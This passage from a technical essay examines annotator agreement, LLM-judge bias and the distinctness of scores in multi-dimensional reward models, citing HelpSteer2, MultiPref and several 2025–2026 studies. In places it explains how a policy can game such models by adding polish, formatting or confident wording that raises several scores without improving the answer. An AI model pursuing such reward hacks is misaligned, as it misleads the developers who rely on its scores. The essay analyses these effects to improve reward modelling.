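The rise in the last row of the table comes from selection alone, because nobody re-rated anything at that stage. For helpfulness, it accounts for 0.085 of the total rise of 0.326. The rise in the middle row reflects both selection and better rating. During that stage the team settled several unclear cases, such as whether coherence covers earlier turns of the conversation. Agreement on coherence more than doubled, and some of that is probably a real improvement, because annotators who interpret the question differently will disagree however careful they are.

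The two effects are easier to separate in the later preference data for the same responses. Wang and colleagues started with a fixed set of judgements on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), which had a weighted kappa of 0.489. They kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. For example, judgements of −3, −1, 2 and 3 reduce to −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so they would drop that pair. This step removed about 10% of the pairs and raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping the pairs whose average rounded to zero, another 22%, raised it to 0.878.

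Selection alone therefore added 0.389, more than the rise in helpfulness in the table. Selection could explain all of that earlier rise, but the scales differ, so this comparison doesn't prove it. The 0.791 describes the labels that survived selection, and developers should expect a new annotator to agree with those labels less often.

HelpSteer2's validation examples are 5% of the filtered data, so they also leave out the most disputed responses. A policy in training will still produce such responses, so a fairer test would use a random sample of the policy's responses, rated by new annotators, with no filtering.

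### Scoring the parts before the whole

One argument for scoring dimensions separately is that people disagree about overall quality because they weigh the dimensions differently. If so, they should agree more on each dimension than on overall quality.

Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, compared annotators' agreement on 200 pairs of responses to creative and other writing tasks, almost all of them in Chinese. He split the pairs at random into two groups. For the first group, three annotators chose the better response overall. For the second, they first scored the responses on five points (fit to the request, expressiveness, readability, richness of content and logic) and then gave an overall preference. They agreed more on each of the five points, and on the overall preference that followed, than on the overall choices in the first group.

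With only about 100 pairs in each group and raw agreement near 70%, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about nine percentage points. Quan measured raw agreement, which can be high on any one of the five points just because most responses do equally well on it. Scoring the five points may also have led the annotators to base their overall choice only on those points, which would raise agreement without making the choice any better.

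HelpSteer2, by contrast, reports that its annotators agreed much more on overall helpfulness than on coherence, complexity or verbosity. Whether people agree more about a single quality than about the response as a whole seems to depend on the quality and on how much the responses differ in it.

### Creativity

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) includes agreement figures from a range of earlier studies of writing and humour. The most relevant are these:

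| Judgement | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| How funny a text is | Crowd workers, 10,000 texts | α = 0.12 |
| How funny a text is | Seven joke writers, 80 texts | α = 0.40 |
| Whether a story passes tests of craft | Experts | κ = 0.39 for structure and pacing, 0.27 for coherence |
| How creative a poem is | Ten poets, 205 poems | α = 0.83 for the pooled ratings |

The poets' figure of 0.83 is higher because it describes ten people's ratings taken together. For a single poet, the averaging formula gives about 0.33, which is in line with the experts on stories. If two raters' scores have a kappa of 0.3, averaging six raters' scores is enough for a reliability of 0.7, but at a kappa of 0.12 it takes 18 raters. HelpSteer2's three annotators per response would not be enough in either case.

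Some recent studies report much closer agreement. For *CreativeInstruct* (2026), three students with a technical background compared the outputs of two systems, and their choices had a kappa of 0.72 for creativity. The guidelines defined creativity, which may have helped. But the study used only 14 prompts for this comparison, and kappa for quality on the same prompts was −0.17, so both figures are weak evidence of how well annotators agree.

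The 36 writing experts in *RAVEL* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.71, with two experts scoring each text. But they scored language models' writing as a whole, and creativity is only one part of that. Each expert also scored all nine texts written to the same instruction, which makes it easier to use a scale consistently.

At the low end of agreement, *How Do Hackathons Foster Creativity?* (2025) had two experienced judges rate 30 software projects. Their kappa for novelty was 0.18 on the coarsest scale and lower on finer ones. They agreed more on usefulness.

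Two reporting practices can make creativity look easier to label than it is. *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) gives a proper agreement statistic, but also notes that two raters' originality scores were mostly within one point of each other. On a five-point scale, two people choosing at random would be that close 52% of the time. *CreativityPrism* (2025), a set of creativity tests for language models, keeps only the tasks where its raters' Fleiss' kappa was at least 0.4. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it leaves out the kinds of creativity that people disagree about most.

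### Personalisation and the missing user

Any competent reader can judge creativity, but personalisation is about fit to one particular person, who is usually not among the annotators. The raters have to imagine the user from the prompt, so close agreement shows only that they imagine a similar user, and they may all be wrong. For example, three adults might all give the cake-sharing answer a 4 for suiting a ten-year-old, when the child who asked already knows fractions and wants the general rule.

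The closest figure in the studies that *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* covers is for translations adapted to another culture. Five raters per language judged the translations, and their agreement had an alpha of 0.45. Even this figure is for agreement on how well a text fits a group of readers.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three annotators to estimate, for each of 150 pairs of responses, how many people out of ten would prefer the first. They then compared the average estimate with the prediction of a widely used reward model. The correlation was 0.80 for prompts with a single correct answer, 0.57 for prompts with several, and 0.47 for 25 pairs from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries.

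No reward model could score answers to a question like "What's the best season of the year?" correctly for everyone, because people's preferences differ. Annotators who are asked to estimate how many people would prefer each answer can report this disagreement, even if they have a clear favourite themselves. But the result is still three annotators' guess about a population. A developer could learn from it that seven in ten people might prefer one answer, but not which people they are.

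A proper test of personalisation labels needs ratings from the users themselves. A developer could ask a few hundred pupils which of two explanations helped them more, ask annotators to predict the answers, and compute kappa between each annotator's predictions and the pupils' answers, instead of between annotators. Pupils aren't perfect judges of what teaches them, so a short quiz afterwards would be a useful second check. Expert labels like those Song and colleagues used for their tutoring model can't replace the pupils' ratings, because experts are also guessing what the pupil needs.

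### Noise or taste

Annotators may disagree because one of them missed something or because they want different things. The HelpSteer team mostly treats wide disagreement as a reason to discard an example. In the 2025 dataset, Wang and colleagues again dropped pairs whose ratings differed by more than two points, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something important. The remaining labels had a kappa of 0.89.

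In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked at what such filters remove. They restored the excluded examples to HelpSteer2 and also studied MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. They called a pair divided if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. In HelpSteer2, 24% of pairs were divided and weighted kappa was 0.389. In MultiPref, 39% were divided and kappa was 0.268. The HelpSteer2 kappa isn't directly comparable with the 0.791 for helpfulness, because it is based on the difference between two ratings, which includes the error in both.

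The team then read samples of the divided pairs and sorted them by likely cause. A pair could have several.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Level of expertise assumed | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preference, but they inferred the causes from the texts, which is weak evidence. Most pairs of responses differ somewhat in length, so a difference in length in a disputed pair doesn't prove that length caused the disagreement. Asking the same annotators again a few weeks later would be more convincing, since most disagreements caused by lapses of attention should disappear, leaving those caused by preference.

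An older result suggests that annotators can resolve much of their disagreement through discussion. It comes from OpenAI's dataset of summary comparisons, which *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes and reuses. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. After they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Some of them may have just given way, but a rise that large is hard to explain if most of the disagreement was about taste. However, summaries leave less room for taste than poems or chat.

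When annotators miss errors at random, averaging more of their ratings brings the training label closer to the truth. But when half want a short answer and half want a long one, the average is a middling score that matches nobody's view, and a majority vote doesn't show how narrow the majority was.

Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models score two responses nearly as far apart when annotators disagree about which is better as when they agree. They trained a regression model on HelpSteer2's combined ratings. On average, its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points where annotators agreed on the winner and by 1.34 points where they were sharply divided. In GRPO, a gap that large on a disputed pair pushes the policy strongly towards the preferences of one side.

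They also built reward models that predict the spread of annotators' opinions. One version predicts a mean and a variance for each response. Another predicts what share of annotators would give each rating from 1 to 5, and classes a response as divisive if it predicts both 1s and 5s. The team measured how often each model ranked a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing would score 50%. The team tested ordinary models by treating a small gap between scores as a sign of disagreement. These models scored between 40% and 49%, and the new ones between 58% and 65%. The version with a variance also picked the preferred response as accurately as a Bradley-Terry model. Even 65% is too low to settle individual cases, but a developer could use the new models to choose which pairs to send to more annotators.

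Padmakumar and colleagues tried a cheaper way to represent disagreement. They had a language model judge each training pair ten times, and the more its verdicts agreed, the larger the gap they required between the reward model's two scores. The required gap was 0.6 for an eight-to-two split and zero for an even split. On prompts with several good answers, the reward model's correlation with the annotators' estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63, and on other prompts it hardly changed. However, ten verdicts from one language model may not vary in the ways that people's judgments do.

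Gooding and Mansoor provide the best evidence that filtering comparisons by agreement changes what a reward model learns. They trained four reward models on 2,000 summary comparisons each: the set with the highest agreement, the set with the lowest, a set matching the range of agreement in the full data, and a random set. The model trained on the full range predicted new human choices best, and the model trained on the lowest agreement did worst. The highest-agreement model probably did less well than the full-range one because people agree most when one summary is obviously bad, and a model learns little about finer differences from such pairs.

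The four models also measured different things. Scores from the model trained on the set with the highest agreement had a Kendall correlation of 0.75 with expert ratings of factual consistency, but only 0.35 with ratings of coherence. For the model trained on the full range of agreement, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.54. Only one model was trained on each set, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

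Nvidia's filters are much less strict than keeping only the highest-agreement set, so the experiment is only weak evidence against them. But it suggests setting the filter separately for each dimension. When annotators disagree about correctness, someone has usually made a mistake that a second look can fix. For creativity, discarding disputed responses could leave mainly the obviously dull and obviously good ones, and the reward model would learn little about the unusual ones in between. For personalisation, a better description of the user may remove the disagreement, because annotators who picture different users will want different levels of difficulty.

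### Language models as annotators

Developers increasingly use LLM judges in place of human annotators, so the same questions about agreement apply to them. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers in *Reliability without Validity*, including models released up to March 2026, and collected about 541,000 verdicts. On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human choice in 79% to 85% of cases, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points below its raw agreement rate.

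Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can explain only a small part of it. They take chance agreement on MT-Bench, where the possible verdicts are A, B and a tie, to be about one third, so raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. The raw percentage leaves out every comparison that the humans called a tie, while kappa appears to include them, so picking a winner in those comparisons lowers only a judge's kappa. The results on RewardBench, which has no ties, fit this explanation. The best judge's raw agreement of 95.6% there should give a kappa of about 0.91, close to the 0.898 that the audit reports.

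Zhang and colleagues saw a related problem when they gave an LLM judge their MultiPref pairs. The judge named a winner in 73.1% of the pairs where people agreed on one and in 73.8% of the pairs where people were divided. A reward model trained on such labels could not learn which choices are contested.

The audit also compared repeatability with position bias, the tendency to favour a response because of its place in the pair. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, gave nearly identical verdicts when it judged the same pairs again, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992. But it chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time, rather than half. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and favoured one position about 62% of the time. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, so judges that reason before giving a verdict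 may do better or worse.

When a multi-dimensional reward model's labels come from a judge that scores one response at a time, the rating scale and the instructions matter more than position. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) used all 120 combinations of ten models, four scales and three levels of detail in the instructions to rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and another 500 for toxicity. They converted all the scores to a 1-to-7 scale and compared them with the average of 10 to 15 human ratings.

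On average, the judges' mean score was 0.11 points away from the human one. But changing the scale alone could move a judge's mean toxicity score by up to 0.93 points. The main cause was a scale from −3 to 3, possibly because a judge reads zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. Longer instructions with examples reduced this effect and raised the judges' agreement with people on toxicity from an alpha of 0.91 to 0.94. They made no difference for sentiment, where alpha was already 0.96.

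GRPO cancels out a constant shift in scores, but shifts that differ between responses change the ranking within a group. On individual sentences, the finer scales (0 to 1 with decimals, and 0 to 100) had an average error of 0.44 points, compared with 0.55 for the two coarser ones. No model was best throughout, and averaging the scores of three different models cut the average deviation from the human scores by more than a third.

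Human raters reached an alpha of only 0.68 on toxicity, but this does not show that these judges are more reliable than people. The alpha measures agreement between individuals, while the judges had the easier task of matching an average of 15 people. Single sentences are also much simpler to rate than a tutoring answer or a story.

The results are far weaker for stories. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares an LLM judge with human ratings of stories written by people. Kendall's correlation was 0.31 for elaboration (the highest of any quality), 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Ignoring ties, 0.23 means the judge and the humans ordered about 62% of pairs the same way, and 0.01 is no better than chance. Noise in the human ratings would also lower them, so the judge may be somewhat better than these correlations indicate.

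Agreement between LLM judges can't replace evidence from human annotators. In the hackathon study, kappa for novelty was 0.59 between two language models and 0.18 between the two human judges. The models may have detected real differences in novelty that the humans judged inconsistently, or they may have learned similar tendencies from similar training data. A developer can only find out by comparing the models' labels with those of enough people to give a stable average.

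## Correlation studies and controlled edits: whether the dimensions are distinct

Agreement studies measure agreement on one dimension at a time. Annotators can agree closely with each other on helpfulness and on correctness while in effect scoring the same quality twice. A reward model trained on their labels would then have two outputs for one quality. Researchers usually check for this by correlating the scores for different dimensions across many responses.

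### Why scores for different qualities correlate

Suppose a tutoring reward model's scores for helpfulness and creativity have a correlation of 0.8. This may be because the two qualities occur together in the answers. A strong language model tends to write answers that are both more helpful and more creative than a weak model's, so accurate scores would correlate across a set of answers from both models.

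The raters can also cause the correlation. Psychologists call this the halo effect: a rater's general impression of a response influences the scores for specific qualities. An annotator who likes the cake-sharing answer may give it a 5 for correctness without noticing that it never says the slices must be equal. LLM judges can make the same mistake, and a reward model trained on such labels learns it.

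Finally, the reward model can create a correlation that isn't in its labels. In the HelpSteer2 design, all five scores are weighted sums of the same internal state. Suppose that state contains three features that vary independently and by the same amount: accuracy, order and polish. Training has produced these two scores (the weights are invented):

correctness = accuracy + 0.5 × polish

coherence = order + 0.5 × polish

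Polish accounts for a fifth of the variance in both the accuracy score and the organisation score, so the correlation between them is 0.2. Even with this low correlation, a policy that learns to add two units of polish gains a full point on both scores without becoming more accurate or better organised.

A correlation coefficient does not show why two scores are correlated. A developer needs to know the cause, because better labels would remove a halo effect but would not stop the model from using one feature for both scores, and real co-occurrence needs no remedy.

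### The HelpSteer2 correlations

Wang and colleagues report Pearson correlations between helpfulness and the other four attributes, for both the original HelpSteer data and HelpSteer2:

| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

The annotators clearly didn't give every attribute the same score. But the low correlation for verbosity is weak evidence about the halo effect, because a high verbosity score isn't praise, so a good overall impression wouldn't necessarily raise it. Correctness and coherence are a better test, and their correlations are much higher.

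The team attributes the drop in coherence's correlation with helpfulness to the newer responses, nearly all of which were coherent. The reported standard deviations support this. A response rated one point lower for coherence was rated, on average, 0.81 points lower for helpfulness in the original data and 0.97 points lower in HelpSteer2. Incoherence still went with at least as large a loss of helpfulness, so the correlation fell because fewer responses were incoherent. The same annotators with the same habits can produce quite different correlations on different sets of responses.

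### A correlation above 1

Random errors in ratings hide part of the correlation between two qualities. Psychological testing has a standard correction for this:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one rating × reliability of the other)

For both helpfulness and correctness, the average of three HelpSteer2 annotators' ratings has a reliability of about 0.92, if their kappa of 0.79 is read as the reliability of one annotator. Dividing 0.943 by 0.92 gives 1.03. The same calculation for the other attributes gives:

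| Attribute | Reliability of the average | Observed correlation with helpfulness | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.92 | 0.943 | 1.03 |
| Coherence | 0.69 | 0.498 | 0.62 |
| Complexity | 0.69 | 0.181 | 0.23 |
| Verbosity | 0.78 | 0.060 | 0.07 |

No correlation can exceed 1, so at least one of the formula's assumptions must be false. The most likely is that the errors in the two ratings are independent, because the same annotator gives both. An annotator who wrongly thinks that a fact in the answer is false will mark it down for both correctness and helpfulness, and so will one who is strict about everything. An annotator who marks down both because they dislike the answer's tone is showing a halo effect. The formula can't separate these kinds of shared error.

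The other assumptions don't rescue it:

- Unlike a correlation, weighted kappa counts a difference in strictness as disagreement. That suits this case, because different annotators rated different responses, so their strictness adds error to the data.
- The team kept the annotators who agreed most, which makes 0.79 too high. With the kappas from before the final filter, the corrected correlation rises to 1.07. It would only fall to 1 if a single annotator's kappa were about 0.85.
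- The dataset gives each response one score per attribute, so 0.943 is presumably a correlation between averages. If it were a correlation between individual ratings, the right reliability would be 0.79 and the result would be 1.19.

Allowing for shared errors, and writing R for the reliability of the averages, the formula becomes

observed correlation = R × true correlation + (1 − R) × correlation between the errors

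If helpfulness and correctness were perfectly correlated, the errors would need a correlation of about 0.29 to produce the observed 0.943. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the true correlation would be 0.94. So the annotators' errors on the two attributes are correlated, but once three ratings are averaged, this explains very little of the observed correlation. Either the two attributes are almost the same on these responses, or the annotators share a bias. The formula treats anything the annotators have in common as part of the true scores, so if a confident tone leads all of them to raise both scores, the effect looks like a real connection between the attributes.

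Averaging also affects the comparison with the first HelpSteer dataset, where only one person rated each response. It might by itself explain why correctness predicts helpfulness better in HelpSteer2. With R at 0.79 for a single annotator, the formula gives a correlation between 0.85 and 0.95 for one HelpSteer2 annotator's correctness and helpfulness ratings, and the lower end matches the 0.853 in the original data. Wang and colleagues instead suggest that factual accuracy matters more once every response is coherent.

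Anyone with the individual ratings could measure the shared errors directly by correlating one annotator's helpfulness scores with a different annotator's correctness scores. Based on the figures above, this correlation should be between 0.74 and 0.79. The difference between it and the correlation within one annotator's ratings would come from errors that an annotator carries from one attribute to the other.

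A developer collecting new labels could go further and have different people rate different dimensions. This is rare because more people then have to read each response. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) had a senior consultant revise their five scoring criteria so that they wouldn't overlap, but a single expert then scored each report on all five. Clear definitions help a rater tell the criteria apart, but the good impression made by a polished report can still affect all five scores.

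### Labels that fail on one dimension

Errors don't always spread from one dimension to another. In *Refining Multidimensional Video Reward Models via Disentangled Influence Functions*, Wang, Xie and Nakayama (2026) studied a reward model that scores generated videos on five dimensions, including visual quality and dynamic degree (the amount of movement). They estimated each training example's self-influence for each dimension, which is roughly how strongly training on a label changes the model's error on that label. A high value suggests that the label doesn't fit the rest of the data, because it is wrong or the example is hard.

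Videos with high self-influence for visual quality often had very low self-influence for dynamic degree, and the two values were almost uncorrelated. A video's label can apparently be reliable on one dimension and doubtful on the other.

The team used these values to clean the training data. When they removed examples according to self-influence on the combined loss, the reward model's average Spearman correlation with the test labels fell slightly, from 0.683 to 0.678. When they instead removed examples that were extreme on any single dimension, the correlation rose to 0.696, with a gain on all five dimensions. A third method, which kept every example but weighted each of its five labels separately and gave less weight to labels with high self-influence, reached 0.694.

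These gains are small, and self-influence can't distinguish a wrong label from a difficult one, so the experiment doesn't show how many labels were wrong. It does give a reason to check each dimension separately. HelpSteer2's final filter was based only on disagreement about helpfulness. If three annotators agreed about a response's helpfulness but gave it 0, 2 and 4 for coherence, it could stay in the data with an unreliable coherence label. Separate weights for each dimension would let a developer keep the helpfulness label and discount the coherence label.

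### A low correlation doesn't mean independence

Some researchers take moderate correlations as evidence that their dimensions are distinct. In *Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning*, Miao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for agents that operate websites, phones and computers. It scores each step on helpfulness, odds of success, efficiency, relevance to the task and coherence with the previous step. The Pearson correlations between the five dimensions were all below 0.47, which the team says indicates independence.

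At a correlation of 0.47, one score accounts for 22% of the variance of the other, so the two are not independent. Some of the dimensions are also related because of how their labels are computed. To label a step, the team simulated several ways the agent might continue from it. Helpfulness depends on whether any of these runs reaches the right result, and odds of success is the share that do. One lucky run can therefore raise both labels, even though there is no rater to show a halo effect.

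Relevance and coherence are yes-or-no labels from GPT-4o, and the correlation between two such labels cannot reach 1 if "yes" is more common for one than for the other. Suppose 80% of steps are relevant, 95% are coherent, and every incoherent step is also irrelevant. The labels then overlap as much as those rates allow, but their correlation is only 0.46.

Miao and colleagues provide better evidence by removing dimensions one at a time. When the reward model used all five scores to choose among an agent's possible actions, the agent completed 35.4% of a set of Android tasks. It completed 33.1% without the helpfulness score and 35.1% without the coherence score. Helpfulness therefore seems to carry information that the other four scores lack, while the difference for coherence is small enough to be due to chance. Unlike a correlation, this kind of test shows whether a score is useful, but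 a useful score may still measure something other than what its name suggests.

### Judges that merge their criteria

When a language model scores several criteria and then gives an overall verdict, the verdict should follow from the separate scores. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) measured how far it does on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions on which a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline answer. Four judges scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale.

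The team fitted a regression that predicts the verdict from the five scores:

overall verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + … + b₅ × style + remainder

They also tried a version with squares and products of the scores, in case the judges combined them in a more complicated way. The remainder's share of the variance is the part of the verdict that the criteria leave unexplained:

| Judge | Unexplained variance |
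|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

These models are all old now, so the percentages may not apply to current judges. Feuer and colleagues interpret the percentages as a failure to follow the rubric, but part of the remainder could be legitimate. The judges were instructed to consider how much each criterion mattered for the kind of question. A judge that puts correctness first for a proof and style first for a poem is following those instructions, but a regression with the same weights for every question can't reproduce its verdicts.

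The team also found Spearman correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria, which limits how much the weights could explain. If the scores were that similar for individual answers, changing the weights would hardly change the total, and most of the remainder would have to come from random variation or something the criteria don't cover.

Feuer and colleagues call the high correlations factor collapse, meaning that five criteria behave almost like one. When the team asked the judges for each criterion separately instead of all in one reply, the scores changed a great deal but the ranking of the models stayed the same, so the correlations probably don't come mainly from judges repeating themselves within a reply. Conciseness did better on the team's tests of distinctness, but the judges largely ignored it in their overall verdicts.

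Some of the collapse could occur because good qualities really do appear together, since the benchmark compares models of very different ability. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026), a later study on the same benchmark, includes a model with only 125 million parameters, whose answers are presumably poor on every criterion. A few models like that would push up the correlations even if the judge scored each criterion accurately.

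In GRPO, all the responses in a group come from one policy, so differences between models can't contribute to the correlations between dimensions. To test whether a reward model's dimensions are distinct, a developer should therefore sample many responses to each prompt from the policy, subtract each dimension's mean score for that prompt, and correlate the remainders between dimensions. High correlations in this test would be more worrying than high correlations across a leaderboard.

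### Internal consistency and its misreading

Researchers often cite Cronbach's alpha as evidence for a set of scores. It measures how consistently several items rank the same things. Its standardised form is the averaging formula for annotators, with items in place of annotators and the average correlation between items in place of kappa.

Feuer and colleagues treat the benchmark's questions as the items and report alphas of about 0.90 or more for completeness, correctness and style. With 500 questions, an average correlation of 0.018 between questions is enough to produce an alpha of 0.90. The high alphas mean that the 500 questions together rank the models stably, but they provide almost no information about the reliability of the single-answer scores that a policy learns from.

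Alpha is even more misleading when the dimensions are the items, because a strong halo effect then looks like excellent reliability. For example, a judge that gives each answer the same score on all five dimensions has an alpha of 1.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that these coefficients may not describe the judge at all. Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions, each containing a known selection of ten facts. Claude Haiku 4.5 then checked every answer for every fact. Its output was usable for 180 answers, and 4.7% of its verdicts on those were wrong.

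Zhu calculated KR-20, the version of alpha for yes-or-no items, and got 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. Even a perfect judge would therefore have fallen below the conventional minimum of 0.7. The coefficient mostly reflects how the answers were built, not how reliable the judge is. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.7%, the average coefficient ranged from 0.01, when every answer had the same chance of containing each fact, to 0.68, when some answers were much more complete than others.

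The close match between 0.522 and 0.523 is partly luck. If the judge's errors had been random, the coefficient would have dropped to about 0.47, but they clustered within particular questions and answers, which pushed it back up. A judge that is too generous to an answer as a whole looks more consistent, because the coefficient counts that generosity as a property of the answer.

Feuer and colleagues compare several judges on one benchmark, which keeps the set of answers constant, but Zhu points out that alpha still may not rank the judges by accuracy. He recommends reporting each coefficient next to its value for the correct labels, along with the judge's false positive and false negative rates. Haiku accepted 10.4% of missing facts and rejected only 0.1% of those present. A developer can see from these rates that the judge is too lenient, but couldn't learn this from alpha.

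### Editing one quality at a time

A stronger test than correlation is to change one quality of a response, keep everything else the same, and score both versions. In unedited responses, scores for different qualities can correlate because good responses tend to be good in several ways. If an edit changes only one quality, this tendency can't explain a change in the score for another.

For the cake-sharing answer, a developer might make four edits and record how each score changes (the numbers are invented):

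| Edit | Helpfulness | Personalisation | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say that the slices must be equal | +0.8 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Replace the simple wording with formal terms | −0.2 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Replace the cake with a more original example | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Add bold headings | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.5 |

The helpfulness and personalisation scores respond well to the edits meant to change them. The creativity score barely rises when an example is replaced with a more original one, and adding bold headings raises it more than twice as much. This model's three scores might still have looked reasonably distinct in a correlation table.

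If annotators also rate the two versions, the developer can tell whether the fault began in the labels or in the reward model. If the annotators' creativity ratings also rise with the bold headings, the labels have a halo effect. If only the reward model's score rises, the model has learned a shortcut that the annotators don't use. Each annotator should see only one version, since anyone who sees both can guess what is being tested.

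In a controlled edit, it is hard to keep everything else the same. Chen and colleagues tested whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence, and they also needed neutral edits that left the claim's strength alone. One kind padded a sentence with filler such as "as is well known". Human annotators decided that in 67.4% of a batch of 46 padded sentences, the padding did change how much the sentence claimed, because calling something well known is itself a claim. An automatic check for such phrases reduced the share to 10.9%, but annotators still disagreed about the padding, and the team dropped both kinds of edit that added length. They kept only 96 of the 190 neutral edits. Without the annotators, the experiment would have counted many of the judges' correct reactions as mistakes.

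The surviving neutral edits also provide a baseline. The judges changed their verdicts after 5.5% of them, so a detection rate should be compared with 5.5% rather than zero:

| Edit | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Extend the claim to another field | 44.5% |
| Strengthen a quantifier | 44.5% |
| Remove a condition | 37.9% |
| Add an intensifier | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | 21.0% |
| Reorder the clauses (neutral) | 8.4% |
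| Change the register (neutral) | 5.3% |
| Change the format (neutral) | 2.9% |

All of the first five edits make a claim too strong, but the judges were about twice as likely to detect some as others. A developer who tested only quantifiers would overestimate how well the judge detects exaggeration in general, so each dimension should be tested with several kinds of edit. The judges also differed widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 56.1% of the edits that should have changed it and Llama 4 Scout on 9.3%, although both kept their verdicts on more than 90% of the neutral edits.

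Chen and colleagues' judges scored only one criterion, so their experiment can't show whether an edit to one quality would have changed the score for another. A test of a multi-dimensional reward model has to check the scores for the other qualities too. If an edit adds a factual error, the score for factual accuracy should fall and the score for tone should stay the same.

### Confident and formatted answers

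Confidence and formatting are obvious features to edit, because a policy can add them to any answer. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five single-score reward models on human comparisons in which the style of the responses conflicts with people's choice. On average, the models scored the preferred response higher in about a third of the pairs (range 20% to 51%), compared with half for guessing. Style can therefore outweigh whatever people valued in the answers, though the test doesn't measure how often it misleads these models on ordinary responses, because the pairs were chosen for the conflict.

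The team used controlled rewrites, such as longer and shorter versions of the same answer, to find a direction c in the reward model's internal state for each attribute. They then changed the weights w that turn the internal state into a score:

new w = w − λ × (w · c) / (c · c) × c

At λ = 1, the score no longer correlates with the attribute over the responses used to find c. A smaller λ removes only part of the correlation. The team chose the value that changed the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary comparisons within a fixed limit. Applying several of these corrections together raised average accuracy on the conflicting pairs by 18 percentage points, to about 51%. This removed most of the bias towards the wrong answer, but left the models no better than guessing on these pairs.

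With a single score, it is hard to tell whether rewarding confident wording is a fault, since people may reasonably prefer a clear statement to a vague one. Separate scores make this easier to judge, because if an edit changes only the tone and the correctness score rises, the correctness score is wrong. A developer could then adjust the weights for correctness without changing those for tone.

In a 2026 study, Feuer and colleagues had language models reformat answers without changing the meaning, and found that judges' scores often moved considerably, some judges' much more than others'. To reduce this effect, they pull all the scores towards the middle of the scale and add random noise, with a guarantee that reformatting will rarely shift the result by more than a chosen amount. This may suit a leaderboard, where the adjusted scores kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings.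 It would work poorly for GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group and so undoes the shrinking while keeping the noise. The shrinking also weakens the scores' response to real improvements by the same factor as their response to formatting.

### Inside two reward models

Separate scores don't by themselves protect a reward model from these effects. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared ArmoRM, the model with 19 objectives, with Skywork, a reward model of the same size that returns a single score. ArmoRM gave higher rewards to more confident and more heavily formatted versions of a response, while Skywork gave them lower rewards. However, each test used only two pairs of responses, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

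Nadaf mainly compares which parts of each model produce the reward. Both models have 32 layers with two components each, and the final internal state is the sum of what the input and these 64 components add. Multiplying a component's addition by the output weights gives its contribution to the score. Nadaf did this for RewardBench response pairs, grouped by whether they test helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity, and listed the ten components that contributed most in each group. He measured the overlap between two lists as the number of components in both divided by the number in at least one.

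For Skywork the overlap was between 0.82 and 1.00, so any two groups shared at least nine of their top ten components. For ArmoRM it was between 0.43 and 0.67, so any two groups still shared six to eight of the ten. ArmoRM therefore seems to use more varied components for different kinds of comparison, as one would hope of a model trained on separate qualities.

This is only indirect evidence about ArmoRM's dimensions, because the four groups are kinds of test question and don't correspond to its 19 scores. By default, Nadaf's software also replaces ArmoRM's gate with a plain average of the weights for all 19 objectives, which blurs the distinctions the comparison is supposed to reveal.

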